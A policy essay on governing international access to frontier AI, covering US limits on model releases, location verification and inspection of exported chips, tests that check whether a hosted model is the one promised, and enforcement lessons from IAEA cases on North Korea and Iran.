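In late June the White House asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first such request before a launch. OpenAI's executives said they sent the government a list of customers and got feedback, but did not know how officials made their decisions. They expected to add some international partners the following week, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. Foreign organisations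 could evidently get onto the list, but there were no published criteria and there was nowhere to appeal.

In July CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for the lists of partners that receive their strongest cyber models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* connects this to Gold Eagle, a new government clearing house for software vulnerabilities. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said that companies take part voluntarily.

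That description is hard to accept after June. When a member of Congress asked how the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. A developer can still decline to take part, but it would risk a letter like the one Anthropic received. That risk weakens any access guarantee a developer gives a foreign government, since the developer may need the US government's approval to honor it.

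European members of NATO have pressed for access to Mythos since the spring. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate it at first. The question was largely off the official agenda when the alliance met in Ankara in July.

### The dispute over British testing

Britain had better access than most allies because of its AI Security Institute, which it set up in 2023 to test advanced models. Leading developers let the institute examine their models before release, but no law or treaty requires them to. The institute was among the bodies that tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch.

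In September 2026 Anthropic did not give the institute its new Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to a set of American organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had withheld a model from the institute. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold new models back from the British testers until the US government had finished its own tests. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

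The official explanation was that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an administration official who gave the reason for the request as "Because they're American companies" and added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That policy is hard to reconcile with Britain's part in testing Fable 5 before its release, unless the Americans had finished their review first.

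On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the decision and that American developers could again share models with the institute before release. According to a Reuters report in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the White House and the two companies had not responded to requests for comment. Nobody has published the terms of the request or the reversal, so Britain cannot easily tell whether the sharing could be stopped again.

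Unlike in the June order, the government only made a request in this episode, so Britain and the companies had no legal order to challenge. Britain also lost early access for its safety testers, not a service for its public. A country in this position may still be able to buy the model after release but can no longer check it beforehand. An agreement in which the recipient relies on its own tests would need to guarantee access for testers separately.

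### Whether a fast cut-off is worth the loss of trust

Access to a model can be suspended quickly and broadly only if the model is a hosted service. A government that believes a model can help attackers has good reason to suspend it before it is certain. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the argument that this is the cautious course and that the technical dispute can come afterwards. If the officials are wrong, customers lose a model for a while, but if they are right and wait, attackers may already have used it.

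The argument supports a short suspension better than a long one. Officials can test a reported jailbreak within days, and after that they should either have better evidence or lift the suspension. The June suspension lasted nearly three weeks, although building and testing the new classifier took up part of that time.

Although it objected, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Amodei had made a similar proposal that month, with third-party assessment and protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein likewise wants Congress to write standards and a procedure. Mayer Brown suggests the more modest step of having Commerce publish the technical features that make a model subject to control, so that every developer would know them in advance. Any of these would help foreign customers somewhat by letting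 them predict which models were at risk.

Trust is harder to measure. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* quotes Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, on relying on one supplier: "It is never a good idea to have one option." The research firm Gartner noted that no government had previously blocked an AI model that customers were already using, and expected it to happen again. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic, soon warned that restrictions on American models could undercut the US strategy for winning the AI race.

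The order did not cause all of the reaction. The EU launched its plan for technological sovereignty in early June, before the letter, and Britain had already set up a £500 million fund for domestic AI. The order strengthened the case for such projects, but there is little evidence yet that customers are leaving. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese models would be an attractive back-up for some uses. Leicht also thought that no country was close enough to the United States in chips and data centres to make the administration reconsider.

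American customers were probably a more immediate restraint. Because Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans, the order also took the models away from American companies, which had reason to complain in Washington. Greenberg Traurig now advises companies to identify which of their users are foreign nationals and to consider nationality checks. If developers build such checks into their services, a future order could cut off foreign users, or a single country, without inconveniencing American voters or businesses.

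## How each side can check the other

The United States sells AI chips abroad on condition that they stay out of China, but it has no reliable way to learn where a chip goes after export. Buyers also have trouble checking the supplier. A ministry that pays for a foreign model does not see which model answers its questions, and a company that imports chips cannot easily rule out a hidden off switch.

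### How many chips reach China

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The number of smuggled chips is unknown. CNAS (2023), an American security think tank, estimated that buyers linked to China could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried. Its 2025 follow-up estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

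*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia chips worth about $1 billion reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. At roughly $31,000 for an H100, that would be about 32,000 chips, or nearly 130,000 a year at that pace. The true number was probably lower, since smugglers charge a premium and newer chips cost more.

Criminal cases give firmer figures, but only for single schemes. In October 2026 US authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes how more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. Investigators in the American cases worked from shipping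 and payment records, months or years after the chips had been shipped.

Chips can also reach restricted buyers by routes other than smuggling. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* mentions an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC. A check on exported Nvidia chips would have missed all of them.

### Chip registers and signal delay

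To check locations, a regulator first needs a chip register like the one Belfield proposes, but one that also records where each chip should be. The US export-control bureau, BIS, has no central register. Its licence and shipping records show how many chips a buyer has received over the years, but not how many are on site today. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that BIS create a register. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls for a global version that follows each chip from the factory to the data centre. Either would depend on foreign resellers, many of them small firms, to report their sales.

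A regulator could then test whether a chip is where the register places it. Satellite positioning is a poor way to do this, because signals are weak inside data centres and a cheat can fake them with about $200 of equipment. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends measuring how long the chip takes to answer a message:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random challenge.
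2. The chip signs its answer with a secret key stored inside it, which proves which chip replied.
3. The landmark times the exchange and works out the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the signal takes *T* milliseconds one way, the chip can be at most *D* = 200*T* km from the landmark.

IAPS applies this to a chip bought by a Japanese company, using a landmark in Osaka. If the chip is in a Tokyo data centre, the signal takes 4.665 milliseconds, so the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka. No part of China is that close, so the chip passes. If the company has secretly resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the signal takes 24.24 milliseconds and the limit is 4,848 km. The area within that distance includes much of China as well as Japan, so the regulator would have to investigate.

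A fast reply proves that the chip is near, since no signal can travel faster than light, but a slow reply proves very little, because internet traffic takes detours and anyone can add a delay. IAPS found that messages between Seoul and Shanghai took about as long as messages between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far away, so some honest owners will fail the test. A regulator could guard against radio or laser links by assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, but the distance limit for the Tokyo chip would then rise to 1,400 km, far enough to include Shanghai. IAPS thinks that a rule this strict might fail to clear more than half of honest chips.

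Chip owners can also cheat by exploiting the allowance that regulators make for slow connections. They keep the chip in a forbidden place and lease a fast private line towards the landmark. Each extra millisecond allowed for the round trip lets them hide about 100 km of line. This would not work from Shanghai if regulators required replies to the Osaka landmark within 5 milliseconds, because even a straight fibre would take nearly 7, but it is a serious problem near borders. IAPS estimates that a line from Kaliningrad in Russia to Gdansk in Poland, about 100 km away, would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month, which is affordable for anyone hiding a large cluster.

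Rajaraman and colleagues propose reducing the slack by putting a 5G radio in the same package as the chip. In their simulations, ordinary 5G left 39.28 milliseconds of slack, enough by their formula to hide a line of about 3,900 km. A low-delay 5G service cut the slack to 2.60 milliseconds, or 260 km. Nobody has built the device, and the simulation had only one chip on an otherwise idle network.

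A thief who extracted a chip's secret key could make another computer answer in the chip's place. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising each chip by small physical differences instead of a key. Their method identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

Even a perfect location check would leave large gaps. It cannot find a chip that is switched off, so it cannot track chips during shipping or storage. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* objects that location does not show who uses a chip or for what. A Chinese company can rent an American chip in Malaysia over the internet, and the check will correctly show only that the chip is in Malaysia.

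*Tracking AI Chips*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that timing checks, backed by physical inspections, are the most practical way to verify a chip's location. It expects these checks to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that their shortcomings have received too little attention.

### The law and the market in 2026

The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have some form of location verification and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion. A House committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia had privately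 told Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, that it could meet the requirements, but Foster had nothing in writing.

By 8 December 2026 the House had added the measure to its annual defence bill, and Congress was on course to pass it within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

Cost is a weak objection. IAPS thought a basic system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald estimate up to $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks, which is still small compared with the price of the chips. They think a system could be working in about a year, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) allowed two to four years.

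Nvidia has acted before the law requires it to. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool that lets customers monitor their chips. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that a year later Nvidia said foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, would have to use the tool to verify the chips' identity and location for BIS audits. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that with the optional version, the data centre's operator installs the reporting software and can switch it off. Making the tool compulsory helps because auditors then have a reason to visit if a chip stops reporting.

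### What inspectors can miss

Inspectors can visit a data centre, read serial numbers and compare them with export records. Avellar and Grunewald rate these visits among the most effective checks, but they require many staff, and BIS has few.

Someone determined to cheat can prepare for an inspection. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. They allege that the men filled a site with non-working replicas, relabelled with the serial numbers of servers that had already gone to China. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during the inspection. Inspectors can detect such replicas by switching the machines on and verifying the chips' identities cryptographically.

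Inspectors may also struggle to get access to the chips. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had tried to inspect its shipments to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, where chips often stayed in boxes for weeks or months. Nvidia came to suspect that the customer "didn't want us to look at all the boxes", according to his testimony in AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to the customer but said it had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. A treaty could avoid this uncertainty by making refusal of an inspection a breach in itself.

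Video inspections are cheaper, but AI can now generate convincing live video of a data centre that does not exist. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors give staff unpredictable instructions during the call, such as to open a particular rack.

A simpler idea is to pick serial numbers at random and ask the owner to deliver those chips to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. If the owner of 2,000 chips has diverted a tenth of them, a request for 29 has about a 95% chance of including at least one that is missing. If the owner has diverted only 1%, the regulator would have to request about 280 for the same chance, which would be a real burden.

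### Training, misuse and stolen weights

A limit on training needs a measure of how much computing a developer has used. An auditor can estimate it from a cloud company's records:

computing used = number of chips × peak speed × share of that speed achieved × time.

An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. A thousand of them running at 40% of that speed would reach 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling in the MIRI draft treaty, in 29 days. The draft leaves a gap by letting anyone keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. At the same speed, those 16 chips would need about five years to reach the ceiling, but they would pass 10²² operations, above which a developer needs approval, in 18 days. Inspectors who never visit such a cluster would have to rely on its owner to request approval.

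Reporting laws have the same weakness. The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission when it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations. This works well with companies that want to obey the law, but a government that suspects a secret project needs other evidence. Scher and colleagues list chip sales, electricity use, spies, whistleblowers, and open sources such as satellite images.

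Inspectors who find a large cluster must still determine whether it is training a new model or running an existing one. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips to detect this. Until those exist, inspectors would need continuous physical access, which few governments would readily grant to foreigners.

Cloud companies could reduce the need for such access by reporting each large customer's usage. Avellar and Grunewald suggest two reports a year. A customer could stay below the reporting threshold by splitting its work among several companies, so the companies would have to share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

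Cloud companies would also have to know who their customers are. Basic identification means collecting a company's name, address and registration. A stricter check would trace its owners and directors and compare them with sanctions lists. An auditor could then ask whether the customer's business explains its use of computing, for example if a small biology laboratory rents thousands of chips. A good front company can pass all of these checks. Avellar and Grunewald also acknowledge that some of the most worrying projects, including work on weapons of mass destruction, might not require exceptional amounts of computing, in which case usage reports would show nothing unusual.

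Passing on model weights is the hardest breach to detect, because copying them leaves the original in place, whereas removing a chip leaves an empty slot. Security auditors can judge whether theft would be difficult by checking who has access, whether the file is encrypted and how fast data can leave the building, but they cannot certify that no copy exists. A model the size of Kimi K3 would take up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. Copying it out over a connection limited to 10 megabits a second would take 26 days, which gives the operator time to notice.

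| Check on the recipient | State of development in December 2026 | How a cheat might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Export and shipping records | In use | False paperwork, resale |
| Inspection of data centres | In use on a small scale | Replica servers, refused access |
| Location by signal delay | Prototypes; Nvidia requires its own location tool from some foreign cloud companies | Private lines, stolen keys, chips left switched off |
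| Random return of chips | Proposal | Swapped serial numbers |
| Customer identification | In use by exporters; stricter checks proposed | Front companies |
| Reports of large training runs | Law in the EU; no international system | Failure to report |
| Audits of customers' cloud use | Proposal | Several accounts or providers |
| Chips that show what they are computing | Research | Physical tampering |
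| Security audits for model weights | In use | A copy that leaves no trace |

Whether these checks are good enough depends on who is trying to evade them. IAPS distinguishes companies that fear discovery, companies that will spend heavily to avoid it, and states that do not mind being discovered. Software alone will deter the first group and make evasion harder for the second, but a treaty also has to account for the third.

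### What a hosted provider can see

A supplier that offers only a hosted service avoids most of these problems. The recipient has no chips or weights to pass on, and it cannot secretly train a frontier model on machines it does not control. The supplier can screen every request for signs of misuse, and because it knows how much each account uses, it can also look for the heavy use that distillation requires.

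The provider still has to guess the purpose of a request from its words. A careful attacker can break a harmful project into harmless questions and send them from different accounts.

Suppliers' privacy promises further limit what they can check. When Microsoft investigated the Israeli defence unit that had stored recordings of Palestinians' calls on its cloud, the company said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's content. That was reassuring for other customers, but it also suggests that Microsoft might not have found out without the press reports.

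Recipients object to this visibility for good reasons. If a government uses a model for tax appeals, medical records or draft laws, a foreign company can learn a great deal about the country's citizens and the government's plans. The company's own government may be able to demand the records. The CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, lets American authorities require American providers to hand over data they store abroad.

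The parties could agree on narrower monitoring. The supplier might count usage without keeping the text, or have software screen requests and staff read only those it flags. The recipient could instead run the screening itself and admit occasional auditors, which would protect its secrets better but require the supplier to trust the people it wants to check. For routine public services, automatic screening with short retention of records is probably enough. Military and intelligence users will want the model on their own machines, and the supplier will then need inspections again.

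### Whether the service is the one promised

No agency checks whether nuclear suppliers honour Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the AI deals of 2024 to 2026 do not appear to create one for access to AI. A recipient can easily count the chips shipped to it, but the quality of a hosted service is much harder to judge, because the provider can change the model, slow it down or make it refuse more requests without amending the contract.

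A provider might promise a particular model but serve a cheaper version, such as one that stores its weights less precisely. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) shows how a customer could detect this. The customer needs answers from both a trusted copy of the model and the service, and tests whether the two sets come from the same distribution.

The customer sends both the same prompts with the same settings and collects several answers to each. It then measures how alike pairs of answers are, for instance by counting the positions at which they have the same character. The statistic, called the squared maximum mean discrepancy, is

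average similarity within the trusted answers + average similarity within the service's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two groups.

If those averages are 0.40, 0.42 and 0.35, the result is 0.12. Two sets of answers from the same model would give a result near zero. To see how large a result chance alone could produce, the customer can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the result each time.

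With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. The alterations included compressed, watermarked and retrained versions of a model. The researchers then tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's open-weight Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released. Customers therefore cannot assume that a service runs the model it advertises without changes, although a change may be neither dishonest nor harmful. A provider may have made it to save money with little loss of quality.

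Later methods get more information from each answer. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test that takes one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a trusted copy of the model, then checks how the copy would have ranked the words the service chose. If the two models are the same, the ranks should be evenly spread. Because the customer sends each prompt to the service only once, the provider is less likely to recognise the test. *DiFR*'s own method also has both sides share the random seed used to choose words. An honest provider's answer should then nearly match the copy's, apart from small numerical differences between machines, so a dishonest provider can deviate much less without being detected.

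All of these tests need a baseline for comparison, but the developer of a closed frontier model does not release its weights. A foreign ministry could save answers from its first week of service and compare later ones with them. This would reveal a change, but it would not detect a model that was weak from the start. It would also flag every ordinary update.

The service that the supplier sells at home may be a better reference. The original test needs only the model's answers, so a recipient could compare its own service with an account in the supplier's country without seeing any weights. This comparison suits a guarantee that the recipient will be treated the same as domestic customers. However, the supplier would have to permit such accounts, and it might recognise them and treat them specially. A treaty could require the developer to admit an independent auditor, who could run the stronger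 tests with a copy of the weights.

Speed and refusals are easier to measure. A ministry can send the same harmless requests every week and record how long the answers take and how many requests the model refuses. To distinguish a refusal rate of 4% from an earlier 2%, it would need about 1,100 requests in each period, assuming the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change. These measurements cannot show why the service got worse. A model may slow down because of congestion rather than deliberate throttling, and a provider may refuse more requests because it has found a new jailbreak. A guarantee should therefore set minimum levels of service, so that the recipient doesn't have to prove a motive to show a breach.

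### Hidden controls and the H20 dispute

Chip buyers also worry that a supplier will deliver what it promised but keep a secret way to control it. China raised this concern publicly on 31 July 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained backdoors. The regulator pointed to calls in the US Congress for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia had designed the H20, a less powerful chip, to meet American limits on sales to China. Washington had blocked its sale in April and agreed in July to let it resume.

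Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and argued that adding them would help hackers. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, location checks by signal delay need neither a kill switch nor a backdoor, and the Chip Security Act does not require either. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, adds that the bill may not be read as requiring kill switches.

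China does not appear to have published any evidence of a backdoor in the H20. It also had a commercial reason to raise doubts, since it wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. But Nvidia's denial could not settle the matter, because testing may find a backdoor but cannot prove that a chip with billions of transistors has none. A later software update could also add one.

The fear also has some basis in what researchers propose. IAPS describes location checks as a way for owners to make verifiable claims about their chips without letting anyone else monitor them at will. The same paper suggests that regulators might one day disable or slow chips whose location they cannot verify. Rajaraman and colleagues build this into their design with short-lived operating permits, much like Petrie's digital licences. A chip renews its permit each time it passes the location test, so cutting its radio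 link also stops it. An earlier design they draw on would respond to a failed test by erasing the key the chip needs to start up. About one legitimate reply in a thousand is too slow, so that design would eventually disable chips whose owners had done nothing wrong. Short-lived permits correct that fault, but whoever issues them can still stop the chip.

A recipient could reasonably accept the timing test and reject the permit. It could insist that the chip's software include no command to stop the chip from working, that independent engineers inspect the code, and that no update take effect without its consent. For American export controls, CSET recommends that a trusted third party run the landmark servers. In a bargain between states, the recipient would want a say in choosing that party, because certification by BIS alone would do little to reassure a government that fears the agency.

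## What happens when a party breaks the bargain

The nuclear system has a set procedure for dealing with a country that breaks its safeguards agreement. But in North Korea's case, more than thirteen years passed between the first finding against it and the first UN sanctions, and by then it had tested a bomb. A country that loses promised supplies has no comparable procedure. It can try treaty law, trade law, investment law or its contract, but most of these give leeway to a government that claims to be protecting national security.

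### From a finding to sanctions

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. If the Board agrees, it must call on the state to correct the breach and must report the case to the UN Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* explains that the process is automatic in theory because the Statute uses the word "shall" at every step.

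In practice the Board has wide discretion, because non-compliance has no agreed definition. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, argues that it means a material breach, one that violates a provision essential to the agreement's purpose. The Board can report a state without proof that it diverted material to a weapon, if the agency "is not able to verify" that there was no diversion. Otherwise a state could escape a finding by locking the inspectors out. By 2022 the Board had reported six countries: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria.

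The Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members can veto them.

| Step | North Korea | Iran, first case | Iran, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board finds non-compliance | April 1993 | September 2005 | June 2025 |
| Board reports to the Council | April 1993 | February 2006 | September 2026 |
| Council resolution calling for compliance | May 1993 | July 2006 | Unlikely, since Russia and China can veto it |
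| UN sanctions | October 2006, after a nuclear test | December 2006 | September 2025, through the 2015 nuclear deal |

### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its full safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. Inspectors soon found signs of undeclared plutonium. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) describes what followed. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection, which North Korea refused. North Korea announced in March that it would leave the NPT, then suspended that decision in June, a day before it took effect. The UN Security Council called for compliance but imposed no sanctions. In June 1994 the IAEA's Board suspended non-medical technical aid to North Korea, which left the agency three days later.

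The two sides then traded access for safeguards in the Agreed Framework of October 1994. The United States promised to arrange about 2,000 megawatts of modern reactors, and fuel oil in the meantime. North Korea froze its own reactors and plutonium plant under IAEA monitoring. It would receive the key nuclear components only after it had fully complied with its safeguards agreement, so the suppliers held back the most valuable part until last. The first reactor was due in 2003, but the builders did not pour its concrete until August 2002.

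In October 2002 the United States said North Korea had admitted to a secret enrichment programme. The consortium building North Korea's reactors stopped oil shipments from December. On 12 December North Korea cited the lost oil as its reason for ending its nuclear freeze, and on 27 December it ordered the inspectors out. On 10 January 2003 it announced it would leave the NPT the next day. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea argued that it had already given this in 1993, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Chronology*.

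The Board reported the case to the Council again in February 2003. In April the Council expressed concern but did not condemn the withdrawal. It imposed sanctions only after North Korea's nuclear test in October 2006. The United States had to drop a proposed ban on all conventional arms sales to the country because China and Russia objected.

The inspectors had done their job within months, and the Council caused the delay. The suppliers acted faster, but by stopping the oil they gave North Korea a reason, or at least an excuse, to expel the inspectors. North Korea could risk this because it already had its own reactor and plutonium.

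### Iran

The Council acted faster on Iran at first. It imposed sanctions in December 2006 and added three more rounds by 2010. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran limited its enrichment to 3.67% and accepted closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions.

The negotiators thought Russia or China might veto any attempt to restore the sanctions, so they included a mechanism called snapback. Any participant could notify the Council of a serious breach by Iran. The sanctions would then return after thirty days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them off, which any permanent member could veto.

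Iran had no such protection against a breach by the other side. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to the nuclear limits. Snapback could not help Iran because it could only restore sanctions on Iran. European governments set up a channel for trade with Iran, but it completed only one transaction, for medical goods, before they closed it in 2023. The deal allowed Iran to stop performing its commitments if sanctions returned. Iran waited a year and then exceeded the limits step by step, eventually enriching uranium to 60%.

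In 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members rejected the attempt because the Americans had already left the deal, according to a statement in Iran International's *E3 says Iran left no choice but to reimpose UN sanctions*. Britain, France and Germany gave notice of snapback on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. Iran argued that the three had also lost their right to use snapback, because their policies amounted to an unannounced withdrawal from the deal.

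Snapback got around the veto, but it could not make governments cooperate. Russia and China maintain that the sanctions expired permanently in October 2025. The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reports that the committee meant to oversee them has no chair and is largely paralysed.

On 12 June 2025 the Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found Iran in non-compliance over undeclared nuclear sites. Israel attacked the next day, the United States joined the attack, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. After a second round of strikes began in February 2026, inspectors lost access to every nuclear site except one power station, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026). Before the attacks Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten weapons by the IAEA's measure,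 and the agency no longer knows where that uranium is.

The Board waited fifteen months after its finding to report Iran to the Council, then voted 23 to 3 to do so. Gauquelin and Zappei (2026), in *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*, describe the move as largely symbolic because Russia and China hold vetoes. In November 2026 Iranian members of parliament debated leaving the NPT.

### What the counterpart would be for AI

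Writers on AI treaties have worked out few details of enforcement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as open questions how to respond to a suspected violation and what back channels governments would need to calm a crisis. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a treaty against superintelligence might need little enforcement, because leaders who understood the danger of an arms race would not want to start one. That reasoning does not apply well to an access bargain, because a small country may gain from reselling chips or copying a model without starting a race.

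An AI agreement would have to respond to violations faster than the Board did. In the fifteen months between the finding against Iran and the report to the Council, a cluster of a thousand Nvidia H100 chips could complete about fifteen training runs of the largest size the MIRI draft treaty would allow.

The supplier of a hosted service can respond to a breach by cutting off access the same day, but the first people to suffer would be patients, taxpayers and companies that had nothing to do with it. A military laboratory with its own chips might hardly notice. The supplier may therefore hesitate to cut off access over a small violation, and the recipient will know this. Smaller penalties are more credible, though they would put less pressure on the government. The supplier could close the accounts of the ministry responsible, withhold the next model or stop new chip shipments while existing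 public services kept running.

No penalty can recall model weights that someone has copied. Under a take-back clause like the one for Tarapur's fuel, the supplier would get only the recipient's promise that it had deleted every copy. The supplier could still withhold newer models and the chips needed to run the old one. That may be enough if the supplier is worried about commercial competition, since an old model soon loses its value, but it is much less reassuring if the model can help someone make a pathogen.

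A recipient might also leave the agreement lawfully. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months' notice for leaving such an agreement, about the shortest time in which a developer has built a large data centre so far. An access agreement would also have to settle what happens to chips and weights already delivered, and the NPT has no equivalent rule for items supplied before a party withdraws.

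### Suspending the safeguards in return

A recipient that loses access may be able to suspend its safeguards obligations. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a material breach of a two-party treaty lets the other side suspend or end it. If the treaty has many members, a state specially affected by the breach may suspend it only in its relations with the state at fault. The injured state normally has to give three months' notice, except in urgent cases. The United States never ratified the convention but treats much of it as customary law.

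Article 60 has no exception for national security, so it reaches further than most of the other remedies. Its usefulness depends on how the parties worded the guarantee. A supplier can hardly commit a material breach of a promise to "facilitate" access, but halting supply of a stated quantity before a stated date would probably qualify. The convention covers only written treaties, although oral promises can also bind a state. In 1933 an international court held Norway to what its foreign minister had told a Danish diplomat about Greenland. India would struggle to apply that precedent to its oral assurance of June 2026 because the exact words are not public.

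The recipient may also owe its safeguards to someone other than the supplier. In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the Board stressed that Iran's safeguards agreement "cannot be unilaterally amended or suspended", even though two other states had bombed Iran's nuclear sites. By the same reasoning, a country that had promised inspections to an international AI agency could not stop them because an American company had cut off its service. To have the right to stop them, the country would need a treaty that covered both access and inspections, or a clause that made one depend on the other.

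Suspension does not itself restore the service, and it puts pressure on the supplier only if the recipient holds something the supplier wants to monitor, as India did with Tarapur's used fuel. A country that has lost a hosted service and has few chips of its own has nothing comparable. Suspension can also lead the other side to do the same. In 2023 Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, over what it called American breaches. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and then withheld some of its own data.

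### Trade law and the security exception

The world trade agreement on goods, GATT, generally forbids export bans, so a country denied AI chips could complain to the World Trade Organization. But Article XXI allows a member to take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security. The action must concern nuclear material or military supplies, or be taken during a war or "other emergency in international relations".

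The United States holds that each government decides for itself whether the exception applies, but WTO panels have disagreed. In 2019, in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine, a panel held that it could check whether an emergency existed, though it then left Russia wide discretion over how to respond. In December 2022 another panel ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium because it found no such emergency. That ruling has no effect because the United States appealed it to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear cases since 2019. Washington had blocked the appointment of new members.

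A cut-off would probably be lawful under GATT during a real international crisis, but not if it were meant to win a tariff dispute. In the second case, the supplier could still block the ruling by the same kind of appeal. China complained about the October 2022 chip controls that December, and the United States replied that the WTO was not the place to settle national security questions. Even a successful complaint leads only to an order to change the measure and, if the supplier refuses, permission to retaliate. The recipient gets no compensation for the months it lost.

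Trade law protects the buyer of a hosted service even less. The WTO's agreement on services mainly governs how a country treats foreign services in its own market, and it has no general ban on restricting service exports.

The wording of a security exception can change the outcome of a dispute. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that an American embargo on Nicaragua violated a 1956 treaty of friendship between the two countries. The treaty's security exception covered measures "necessary" for security but lacked GATT's words "which it considers", so the judges decided for themselves that the embargo was not necessary. An AI agreement could use the narrower wording, but the supplier might still withdraw from the agreement. In October 2018, under another friendship treaty, the court ordered the United States to let medicine, food and aircraft safety parts reach Iran. The United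 States announced the same day that it would end that treaty.

### Investment claims and contracts

Investment treaties let a foreign investor claim compensation from the government of the country where it invested. Someone who subscribes to an American AI service has probably not invested in the United States. The United Arab Emirates has invested there by financing data centres, but it has no investment treaty with the United States, and neither does India or Saudi Arabia. The American model treaty also makes an exception for security measures that a government "considers necessary".

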